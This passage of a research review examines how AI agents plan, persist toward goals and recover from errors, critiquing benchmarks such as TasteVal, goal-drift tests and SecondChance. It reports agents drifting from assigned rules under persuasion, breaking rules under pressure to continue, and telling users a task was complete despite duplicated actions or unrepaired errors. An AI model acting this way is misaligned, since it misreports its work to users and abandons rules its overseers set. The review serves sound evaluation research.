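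Huang and colleagues also tried changing the second ability directly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct and complete list of the facts that could ever become true, and its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 55% to 70%. An incomplete list reduced it to 37%, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because its programs described the world incorrectly. In the two-ability model, the complete list raised structural enumeration and had no detectable effect on operational reasoning. The pattern was similar in Gemma-4-12B.

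This selective effect is better evidence than uneven scores, but the details weaken it. Nearly all the gain was on one of the three structural question types. Accuracy fell from 54% to 52% on the facts that every plan must pass through, and rose from 7% to 10% on impossible actions. If all three types depended on one ability, help with it should have had a wider effect. The researchers also conclude that the second dimension responds only to who does the enumerating. But letting the model analyse its failed attempts and try again, without a list, raised its structural ability at least as much as the complete list did, and raised its operational ability too.

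### Checking the case for two dimensions

To allow for the extra parameters in models with more abilities, Huang and colleagues used two standard penalties, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). For both, lower is better:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data, and n is the sample size. Both criteria were lower for the two-ability model than for the one-ability model. But the BIC result depends on n, and the published figures imply an n that is hard to defend.

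Subtracting the first formula from the second gives BIC − AIC = k × (ln(n) − 2). For the one-ability model, k is 1,089, AIC is 21,244.7 and BIC is 21,459.5. The difference is 214.8, so ln(n) is 2 + 214.8 ÷ 1,089 = 2.197, and n is 9. The figures for the two-ability model also give an n of 9. The appendix describes the sample as nine models in three conditions, or 27 respondents, each answering 1,040 questions. The n used to calculate BIC therefore seems to be the number of models, even though the analysis treats each combination of model and condition as a separate respondent.

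The second ability adds another 1,089 parameters and reduces −2 ln(L) by about 2,444. The two-ability model has the lower BIC only if 1,089 × ln(n) is less than 2,444, meaning n is below 9.4.

| What counts as the sample | n | Which model BIC prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | Two abilities, by 52 |
| Combinations of model and condition | 27 | One ability, by 1,145 |
| Individual answers | 28,080 | One ability, by 8,710 |

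One can argue for the smallest number because three runs of the same model are not independent, but a conclusion that reverses between 9 and 10 is not robust. BIC is also an approximation for samples that are large compared with the number of parameters, and here there are at least 1,089 parameters and at most 27 respondents. The fitting procedure also discouraged extreme values, so the parameters were less free than either penalty assumes.

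Testing models on hidden answers avoids these problems. Huang and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each model to the rest and measured the probability it gave to the hidden ones. The geometric mean of these probabilities was 70.0% with one ability and 72.3% with two. Two abilities therefore predict better than one, and this result doesn't depend on the penalties. Three and four abilities did slightly better still, at 72.6% and 72.7%, so the evidence is stronger for more than one ability than for exactly two.

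Even this comparison may favour two abilities too much. The hidden answers came from respondents and questions that also appeared in the rest of the data, so the test measures how well each statistical model fills gaps, not how well it would predict a new AI model's answers. The one-ability model also gave every question the same sensitivity to ability. Letting sensitivity vary by question, as α does in Epoch AI's index, could allow a one-ability model to represent questions on which strong AI models have little advantage. Representing those questions is much of what the second ability does now. The case for two kinds of planning ability is plausible but incomplete until someone tests that version.

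Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, found another possible division within planning. They scored models on outlining the whole solution to a mathematical problem and, separately, on choosing the next step of a partial solution. GPT-5.2 was better than DeepSeek-V3.2 at outlining (85% to 76%) but worse at choosing the next step (41% to 46%). If both tasks measured a single planning ability, such a crossover could happen only by chance. But the scores measure agreement with one reference solution, so a model can lose marks for a sensible step that the reference doesn't include. Problems with answer format also seem to have affected some scores, since a large Qwen3 reasoning model got 7% for outlining while a much smaller one got 40%.

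### Separating the choice from the work

The easiest way to compare planning with execution is to give an agent the same kind of job with and without instructions. LogicStar's *CodeTaste* does this for refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. The best score for matching the changes that human developers had made was 69.6% when agents had detailed instructions, and 7.9% when they knew only which part of the program needed improvement. Choosing the changes may just be harder than making them, but the second score is also low partly because developers can reorganise a program in many good ways. Although *CodeTaste* also checks whether the tests still pass, an agent that makes a different but equally good improvement still gets a low score for agreement.

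*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a better design, in which the model under test decides what to do but doesn't carry it out. The tasks are eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. The model describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, and the first model then decides what to try next. Because every model relies on the same coder, differences in their results should come mainly from how well they choose experiments and interpret the outcomes. Human experts worked under the same conditions, including the same coder.

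The main measure is the ratio of the computing time an expert needed to reach a given score to the time the model needed. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the ratio is 2. Each run had up to 40 hours on one processor. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Models were compared with the best expert attempt at each task, so this model chose experiments more efficiently than strong human researchers.

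Dividing the work could have disadvantaged models, since a researcher who never sees the code may miss useful details. So Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Opus 4.8 do everything itself. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coder. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. The similar scores suggest that dividing the work hurts performance little. They don't show that choosing and coding are the same skill, because the same model did both in each set-up and the ratio between the scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.67.

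TasteVal also does not show that choosing experiments is separate from general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index predicted 95% of the variation in the logarithm of TasteVal scores, using one straight line for models released before December 2025 and another for later models. But release date predicted 96%, so the two measures may agree only because both rose over time, as in Krakauer's data.

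Choosing experiments may itself involve several skills. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. *rTaste* (2026) tests some of these skills separately by having agents propose five experiments, predict whether each will succeed and rank them. Another program then attempts all five, so evaluators can see whether a lower-ranked experiment would have worked better.

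Models also do worse on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), another test of research judgement, in which they judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Picking a worthwhile project may be a different skill from picking the next experiment within one. But TASTE scores agreement with people's preferences, whereas TasteVal scores results, so the scores could differ even if both tests measured the same skill.

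TasteVal's design could also show whether planning and execution are separate skills if evaluators varied the coder as well as the chooser. They could take ten models of similar overall strength and pair each one as the chooser with each one as the coder. If the models that chose best also coded best, a single ranking would describe them. If the two rankings differed, and the difference persisted on new tasks, planning and execution would be at least partly separate.

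## Goal persistence

An agent that plans well and carries out each step correctly can still leave a task unfinished. "Goal persistence" can mean remembering the goal, being able to pursue it or putting in the effort. Suppose the telephone company's support agent closes a call while the customer still has no mobile data. Any of the three could have failed:

- **Memory.** The customer asks a long series of questions about cheaper plans. The agent changes the plan, records the call as a request about prices and closes it. If a supervisor asked why the customer had called, the agent would say it was about prices.
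- **Ability.** The agent writes that it must restore the customer's data. It switches roaming off and on again four times, but it doesn't know that the phone has a roaming setting of its own, and it runs out of steps.
- **Effort.** The agent writes that it still needs to confirm the repair with a speed test, which it has done correctly on many other calls. It then tells the customer that the data should be working and closes the call.

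Each call would need a different kind of help to succeed: a reminder of the goal, a missing fact or a push to continue. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents act as personal assistants over many simulated days, tested the first two. Supplying missing facts let agents complete some tasks they had otherwise failed. Reminders could restart a stalled action, but the agent still might not finish the remaining work in time, so forgetting can't have been the only problem.

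Strong agents now seem to rarely forget their goals. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, had four agents build browser games from written specifications. Depending on the agent, the median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and hundreds of tool calls. The agents rarely lost track of the goal, yet the best scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games did what the specifications required. People preferred games from the agents that tested the running game and not just its code.

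### Ability and propensity

Remembering a goal and knowing how to reach it are capabilities, while putting in effort is a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. More capability shouldn't make an agent worse at a task, but a propensity can hurt performance by being too strong or too weak.

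Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this with an item response model that has two limits:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls near the limits. The constant A makes P equal to 1 in the middle of the range. If the range runs from −2 to 2 and a is 1.65, an agent with θ = 0 is certain to succeed, one with θ = 2 has a 54% chance, and one with θ = 4 has a 4% chance. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes an ordinary model of ability.

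It also seems possible for an agent to be too persistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on trajectories of different lengths. The agent trained on the shortest ones gave up too soon. The agent trained on the longest ones was the most persistent at recovering from problems, but on easier tasks it sometimes kept revising a working program until it broke. On one easy task it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, versus 5 of 8 for an agent trained on shorter trajectories, and its runs were nearly twice as long. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success, but its successful runs also tended to be longer across the whole benchmark.

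It is less clear how much propensities add to predictions of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added propensities such as risk aversion to the ADeLe Team's 18 abilities and predicted which questions models would answer correctly. On unfamiliar benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 0.019 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks, but they tested no such tasks and did not measure persistence.

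### Actual results and achievable results

A poor result can come from low ability or low effort. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (achievable result − random result).

Each result is an average over many attempts. The random result comes from choosing actions at random. The achievable result is the best that an agent with the same relevant abilities could expect if it used them fully. A score of 1 means the model fully used those abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

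Suppose two models each choose two blocks and stack them, aiming for the highest possible tower. Random choices give an average of 15 cm. Model A measures blocks accurately enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. Model B measures less accurately and could average only 16 cm, but it averages 15.9 cm. Goal-directedness is a model's actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, so A scores 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 and B scores 0.9 ÷ 1 = 0.9. B makes fuller use of its ability even though A builds higher towers.

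### The blocks tasks

Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement was noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the models were told they could measure each block any number of times. If two blocks are 9.5 and 9 cm high, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 35% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each cuts this to about 11%, so better accuracy depends more on persistence in measuring than on skill.

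| Task | What the model does | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measures the blocks and builds the highest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Is told the heights and divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | Listing arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Also builds the towers, although some actions go wrong and irrelevant text sometimes appears | The three abilities above, plus building a given arrangement |
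| Combined | Does the same without being told the heights | All of these |

To find the achievable result for information gathering, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. A simulation then added some of these errors to the true heights of the blocks in a real attempt, chose the two blocks that looked tallest, and added up their true heights. Suppose the blocks are 9.5, 9.0 and 8.8 cm high and the errors are −0.1, −0.3 and +0.2. The blocks appear to be 9.4, 8.7 and 9.0 cm high, so the simulation chooses the first and third, whose true total is 18.3 cm, slightly below the best possible 18.5. The average of 10,000 such simulations is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was the whole task.

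For the other tasks, the simulation also considered only as many arrangements as the model had listed, and it included the model's typical mistakes in choosing and building.

### What the eight models did

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on the two tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. No model did the planning and building task perfectly, but these two scored very highly for goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

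Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each, and then continued without taking them. The towers it built were not the best possible. It had identified the better method and could have used it, so this looks like a lack of effort.

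The length of the record doesn't fully explain such failures. The researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one without clearing the record, then asked for the towers. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, even though the record was at least as long.

The models' ranking by goal-directedness was roughly the same on all four tasks but differed from their ranking by performance. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Two further tests gave similar rankings. One counted how many measurements models took when they only had to estimate a height. In the other, a tower collapsed during building and the model could either start again or give up. However, the collapsing tower test didn't reproduce the ranking for the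 Gemini models, which were three of the eight models.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it was still far from the achievable result.

Models' ranking by goal-directedness did not change between tasks that need different skills, so a lack of particular skills does not explain why they fell short. That ranking also did not match their ranking by performance, so a lack of general ability does not explain it either. The remaining explanation is that each model has a disposition to use its abilities more or less fully, which is similar across tasks. Effort would then be a part of agency that is general across tasks but separate from ability.

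### How well the argument holds up

With only eight models, the rank correlation between two tasks has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and models from the same company are not independent. All the tasks used the same blocks world, and two of them relied on the same measuring step, so the consistency might not extend to software or customer service.

The achievable result is also correct only if models try hard on the subtasks. A model that measured every block once, both when measuring was the whole task and when it was part of a larger one, could score 1 because its low effort would count as low ability. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, and the drop in measurements supports this. But they also treat the number of measurements in the subtask as a sign of goal-directedness, which implies that effort varies there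 too. Their formula therefore measures how much effort falls when a task gets larger, not the model's overall effort.

A large task may also require an ability that none of the subtasks tests. A model might make a planning error, taking too few measurements because it misjudges how much accuracy will matter later. The researchers read the models' logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. On three of the four tasks, though, the models had needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

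The experiment left out thinking models because they often generated the environment's replies themselves instead of waiting for them. This is its most serious limitation today, because leading agents usually reason before they act, so the 2025 ranking is a poor guide to them.

A later experiment does support the claim that models' default effort falls short of their ability. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave three models ten hard optimisation problems. They told the models not to stop until the task was fully done, and repeated the instruction up to six times when a model tried to stop. Tool calls rose from 12.8 to 32.5 per run, and the share of runs with a valid solution rose from 60.0% to 78.9%. The quality of the best solution rose from 0.650 before any repetition to 0.780 after six, with no gain after the fourth.

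The models' parameters hadn't changed, so the models must already have been able to do better. Effort may not fully explain the improvement, because an instruction to continue also implies that the current answer isn't good enough. In other tasks, which agents could complete only by breaking a rule, the same kind of pressure made them break it more often.

### Pursuing a goal with the wrong map

An agent can also miss its goal because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids with walls. The model could see the whole grid at every step, so it didn't need to remember the layout. It made the best available move 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide.

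To estimate the model's internal map of each grid, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The network classified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many mistakes may come from a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

That figure needs a baseline, because at least one of the four possible moves is best on any map, so a quarter or more of the mistakes would count as best moves even on a random map. Changing the internal activity at the single layers and positions used for the reconstruction had no effect on the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model relies on this map.

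The same study tested whether the model could be distracted from its goal. In some grids the model had to collect a key to open a door, which it always did. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so the key was only a minor distraction.

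### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it by having agents manage shares for a fictional investment firm. The agent's instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles argued for a competing one, such as cutting carbon emissions. No share served both goals, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was pursuing. If it put 80% of its budget into shares that served its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

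In a harder version, agents temporarily pursued the competing goal first, then had to return to the main goal without a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Agents were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy new ones that served the wrong goal. When asked at the end to state their goals, agents that had drifted more gave the wrong goal more often, so some may have lost the main goal altogether.

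Agents usually drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long run of one repeated token, so length alone did not explain the drift. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their own record, as models did in the running-sum experiment, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

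Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the share-trading test with newer models. Seven models or variants showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had each one take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers changed its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal.

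| Model | After taking over a drifting run | After its instructions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued to drift | Adopted the new goal |
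| Qwen3-235B | Continued to drift | Kept the old goal |

The two thinking models in the middle of the table had not forgotten the goal. In a longer test, several models spent new money on the right shares but kept the shares they already held, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget. They had recovered completely in other tests, so they probably didn't lack the ability. Unclear instructions may explain some of the drift, because GPT-5 mini drifted when the instructions didn't explicitly say that the budget included existing shares.

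These results fit a single, general disposition less well than the results of the blocks tasks do. When a user's message contradicted the original instructions, Qwen3 followed the instructions more often than the Gemini models did, but only the Gemini models adopted the new goal when the instructions themselves changed. This reversal is hard to explain if both tests measure the same tendency. However, the contradictory message also tests whose instructions a model puts first, which is different from persistence.

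### Drift that depends on the goal

How well an agent sticks to a goal may depend on what the goal is. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents a standing rule and a series of 12 programming requests. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth request when it put speed ahead of security, but showed no such drift when the rule put security first.

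GPT-5 mini could follow the rules it tended to abandon. When the code contained no objections, it always obeyed a rule to pass on users' data without anonymising it, but when comments argued for privacy, it broke the rule almost every time. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, away from privacy. A single persistence score for each agent would hide these differences. The evidence covers only three pairs of values, all related to safety, with ten runs for each condition.

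Some of this drift may be reasonable. One of the comments warned that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law, which could be a good reason to stop and ask. In an emergency room test by Menon and colleagues, the assigned goal was to see insured patients first, and an agent that put the sickest first counted as drifting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that measures of goal persistence are not yet standardised and that distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem.

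### Does persistence improve with general capability?

Newer models are better at keeping to a goal under pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal in the share-trading test, and its successors did not. The agents that built games rarely lost track of their goal over several hours. In the blocks tasks, the two most goal-directed models were the newest of the eight.

Among models of similar age, the relation between general capability and goal persistence is much weaker. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. More forceful instructions greatly reduced drift in all four. In the later experiment, GPT-5 mini recovered from an inherited drifting run more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it was the smaller and cheaper model in its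 family. Training choices may therefore matter as much as general capability.

Current agents still leave many long tasks unfinished. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 15 models tested in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), completed only 37 of 77 command-line tasks. The benchmark's developers think part of the difficulty is sustaining productive work, but the completion rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the agents lacked the ability to finish or stopped trying too soon.

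## Error recovery

An agent that never loses sight of its goal can still fail because it leaves a mistake unrepaired. In the support call, the agent switched on roaming for the daughter's line when it meant to change the customer's. A full recovery had six parts:

1. **Noticing** that something was wrong, since the customer still had no data.
2. **Locating** the mistake, which was the command with the wrong line number.
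3. **Repairing** it by correcting the settings of both lines.
4. **Telling the user** about the mistaken change.
5. **Finishing** the call by confirming that the data worked.
6. **Keeping the repair**, which meant not changing the daughter's line again later in the call.

The order can vary, since an agent may repair the mistake before telling the customer. Many benchmarks score only whether the agent finishes. Newer ones that score other parts of recovery are relevant to both of the report's questions, which are whether recovery is distinct from ordinary competence and whether it has separate parts.

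### The same task with and without a fault

Sah and colleagues had agents attempt each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault was always a lost confirmation, meaning the server made the change but the agent received only an error. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, produced 2,880 pairs of runs on 12 tasks. They succeeded in 83.5% of the runs without a fault. In the pairs where the run without a fault succeeded, the run with a fault also succeeded 46.7% of the time. Sah and colleagues conclude that competence and recovery are "distinct dimensions".

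The gap can't establish that, because a single ability also produces lower scores on harder tasks. The results for individual tasks raise a more serious doubt about whether the recovery score measures an ability of the model at all. In a third of the pairs, the harness resent a failed request up to three times. Under this policy, recovery was either 0% or 100% on eight of the 11 tasks that the agents could do when there was no fault. For example, the version-control system Git rejects duplicate release tags, so resending was harmless and all 80 runs recovered, but a customer-records service carried out the repeated request, and all 80 runs failed.

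A follow-up with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, confirms that recovery depends heavily on the server. The harness attached an identifying key to each request, which lets a server that supports keys recognise a repeat and ignore it. With the same models and tasks, recovery rose from 33.2% of the pairs when only some servers supported keys to 97.2% when all of them did.

The follow-up also provides evidence on whether recovery is one quantity or depends on when a fault occurs. On four tasks, simple resending recovered 77% of runs if the fault came before the server changed anything, 43% if it came after the change, and none if it came halfway through. Checking the state before resending raised recovery from halfway faults to 26%, entirely because it solved one of the four tasks. Sah and colleagues describe recovery as a property of the whole system that varies with the timing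 of the fault. That fits their data better than a second dimension of ability. To show such a dimension, they would need to test many models and find that they rank differently with and without faults, but they tested four.

### When the model decides whether to try again

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) left the decision to the model. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked with simulated services for billing, email and software releases, and were told to do everything exactly once. After a lost confirmation, the six strongest duplicated the change in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs. So recovery from this fault improves with general capability.

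Checking whether a request went through doesn't help if it is still on its way. The agent sees no change and sends the request again, and then both go through. In this situation, the strongest models created duplicates in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request can be delayed.

Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the design of the service. For faults that a check could resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the service for 30%. For faults that a check could not resolve, the model accounted for 8% and the service for 81%. A benchmark made up of these unresolvable faults would make nearly all models look equally bad at recovery, even if their abilities differed. Agents were also poor at reporting the damage. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they told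 the user that the task was complete.

### Resuming from a saved mistake

An agent's own mistakes, unlike a lost confirmation, often produce no error message. For example, a command that enables roaming on the wrong line reports success. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, therefore collected mistakes that agents had made by themselves. Ten models with downloadable parameters made 4,568 attempts at tasks from three benchmarks: τ²-Bench, BFCL (scripted series of requests that require tool calls) and AppWorld (chores across simulated personal apps). A program flagged changes that departed from the reference solution. The researchers then used a fixed procedure to select 129 errors from the flagged changes: 38 from τ²-Bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld.

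For each error they saved the conversation and the exact state of the environment just afterwards. Twelve models then continued from the same saved points, usually inheriting another model's mistake. They did so with four levels of help:

- no help;
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake;
- the location of the mistaken action;
- a repair plan, which also described the damage and, where one was known, a tested way to undo it.

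Two OpenAI models were not run on AppWorld, which left a total of 5,760 continuations. A complete recovery required the model to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. In τ²-Bench, the model also had to tell the simulated customer about the error and make no false claims.

| Help | Error corrected, all models | Complete recovery, all models | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
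|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 16% |
| Notice | 2.3% | 1.9% | 15% |
| Location | 2.3% | 1.7% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 10.5% | 5.0% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol performed best at every level, although it was not tested on AppWorld, where the other models did poorly. Recovery rates are low partly because the researchers knew of a fix for only 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 had none. Even when given a plan, GPT-6.1-sol completed only 54% of recoveries on the 37 fixable errors in τ²-Bench and BFCL.

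### What a warning changes

Telling the models that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference to most of them. Without a plan, 11 of the 12 models corrected none of the τ²-Bench errors, even when they were told which command was wrong. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which corrected more errors with each level of help, rising from 24% to 29%, 37% and 42%. On BFCL, even GPT-6.1-sol did not improve until it had a plan.

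The experiment shows that these models lack more than the ability to notice and locate errors, but it doesn't show that noticing is unimportant. If an agent has to clear every stage to recover, removing one obstacle helps little while another remains. For example, if an agent notices half of its errors and can repair 4% of those it notices, it recovers from 2% of all its errors. Pointing out every error would raise that only to 4%.

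In a further experiment, ten models continued from 18 of the BFCL errors, which gave 180 runs at each level of help. They corrected the error in 4 runs without help, in 48 with a plan and in 74 when the plan listed the exact commands to send. More than half of the runs failed even with the exact commands, which is a failure of execution more than of diagnosis.

Dokme and colleagues then had the harness make the repair. The models finished the task in 83 of 180 runs, compared with 27 when they had only a plan. From a clean start, with no error, they finished 64. The difference between 83 and 64 could be chance, but it suggests that once the damage is gone, finishing depends mostly on ordinary competence at the task. Of the runs the harness repaired, 17 ended with the repair undone. Models rarely undid their own repairs, and among the 168 runs with a plan in which they corrected the error,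 they undid the correction at least once in 18.

### Finishing without repairing

Some agents finish the task without fixing the original error. In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the benchmark's own tests, but 40 of them still contained the error, in some cases a duplicate payment. An evaluator who counted only finished tasks would have recorded all 84 as successes.

The reverse also happens. The table shows five of the models on the 38 τ²-Bench errors, all with a repair plan:

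| Model | Errors corrected | Tasks passed | Complete recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3 | 14 | 2 |

Llama corrected more errors than Qwen3.5 but completed no recoveries, while Qwen3.5 completed two, a difference that could easily be luck. On BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more errors than Gemma-4-31B (16 to 11) but completed fewer recoveries (seven to nine), and this reversal is just as uncertain.

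The crossover between correcting the error and passing the task is better supported. Qwen3.5 leads in tasks passed by about 3.7 standard errors, and Llama leads in corrections by about 2.1. In repeated runs on the fixable τ²-Bench errors, Llama again corrected 34 of 54 but passed only one. A single ability can't easily produce this pattern. However, Llama corrected errors only when it had a plan, so it may be good at following repair instructions and not at recovery as a whole.

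An agent can also tell the user about an error without repairing it, or repair it before telling the user. With a plan, the small model gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of its τ²-Bench runs but never corrected it. GPT-6.1-sol often made the repair first and told the customer afterwards. In the repeated runs, it made a complete recovery in 32 of 54 when it knew only the error's location, and in 44 of 54 when it had a plan that included asking the customer. If a complete recovery also required the customer's agreement beforehand, those totals would fall to 2 and 43. An agent's recovery score therefore depends on whether the evaluator thinks it must also tell the user about the error or ask before repairing it.

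### One capacity or several?

GPT-6.1-sol's lead on most measures looks like a sign of a general capacity, but one strong model can create a correlation by itself. GPT-6.1-sol corrected the most errors in both benchmarks it took, and without a plan it told τ²-Bench customers about the error in 74% of runs, compared with at most 6% for any other model. In τ²-Bench runs with a plan, the correlation across the 12 models between errors corrected and tasks passed is 0.60, but it falls to 0.01 when GPT-6.1-sol is excluded. Most of the other models passed almost no tasks, so the lower figure doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated. On BFCL the correlation is 0.87, but every run that passed the task there had also corrected the error, so the two scores were bound to rise together.

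GPT-5.5's results, which come only from the repeated runs, are the best evidence that recovering from errors differs from finishing tasks. On the 18 fixable τ²-Bench errors, with three unaided attempts at each, GPT-5.5 passed the task in 36 of 54 runs but never corrected the error. GPT-6.1-sol passed in 50 runs and corrected the error in 27. A one-ability model, P = σ(θ − b), allows a rough check of whether a difference in overall strength could explain this. GPT-6.1-sol's odds of passing were 50 to 4, or 12.5, and GPT-5.5's were 36 to 18, or 2. Under that model, their odds of correcting the error should differ by the same factor, 6.25. GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error in half its runs, so GPT-5.5 should have done so in about 14%, or seven of the 54, rather than none.

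The shortfall from seven to none is only suggestive, because all 54 runs come from 14 telephone-support tasks and nearly all the errors are changes to the wrong item, such as the wrong phone line. It may also reflect a propensity rather than a lack of ability, since GPT-5.5 corrected 29 of the errors with a plan. It may not have treated an error outside the customer's request as its job.

The choice of models limits all these comparisons. The 12 models did not include Claude, Gemini, GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.1-sol ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers turned thinking off in the Qwen3 models. In the running-sum experiment, thinking protected models from the mistakes in their own record, so letting the models think more might change the results a good deal.

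### Why other agents seem to recover so often

Duan and colleagues report far better recovery. Agents recovered without help from 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median recovery took two or three steps. Agents usually took about one step to notice an error, but repairing it took anywhere from a step or two to dozens.

The difference comes mainly from the kind of error sampled. Duan and colleagues counted every error they could find in a run, including brief slips. In one example, an agent looking for flights typed its departure city into the browser's address bar. The next screenshot showed the problem, and nothing had changed permanently. *SecondChance* included only errors that left a wrong value in stored data, usually behind a message reporting success.

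Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, selected even more strongly for stubborn errors. They traced each of 619 failed runs by six desktop agents to the earliest harmful action that the agent never undid. Half of the errors that eventually became evident took at least 17 steps to do so. When agents resumed their own failed runs without a warning, they noticed the error in at most 44% of runs, and no agent completed more than 25.5% of tasks, even counting the best of three attempts. An agent may therefore recover from most of its errors and still fail on the few that such a sample includes.

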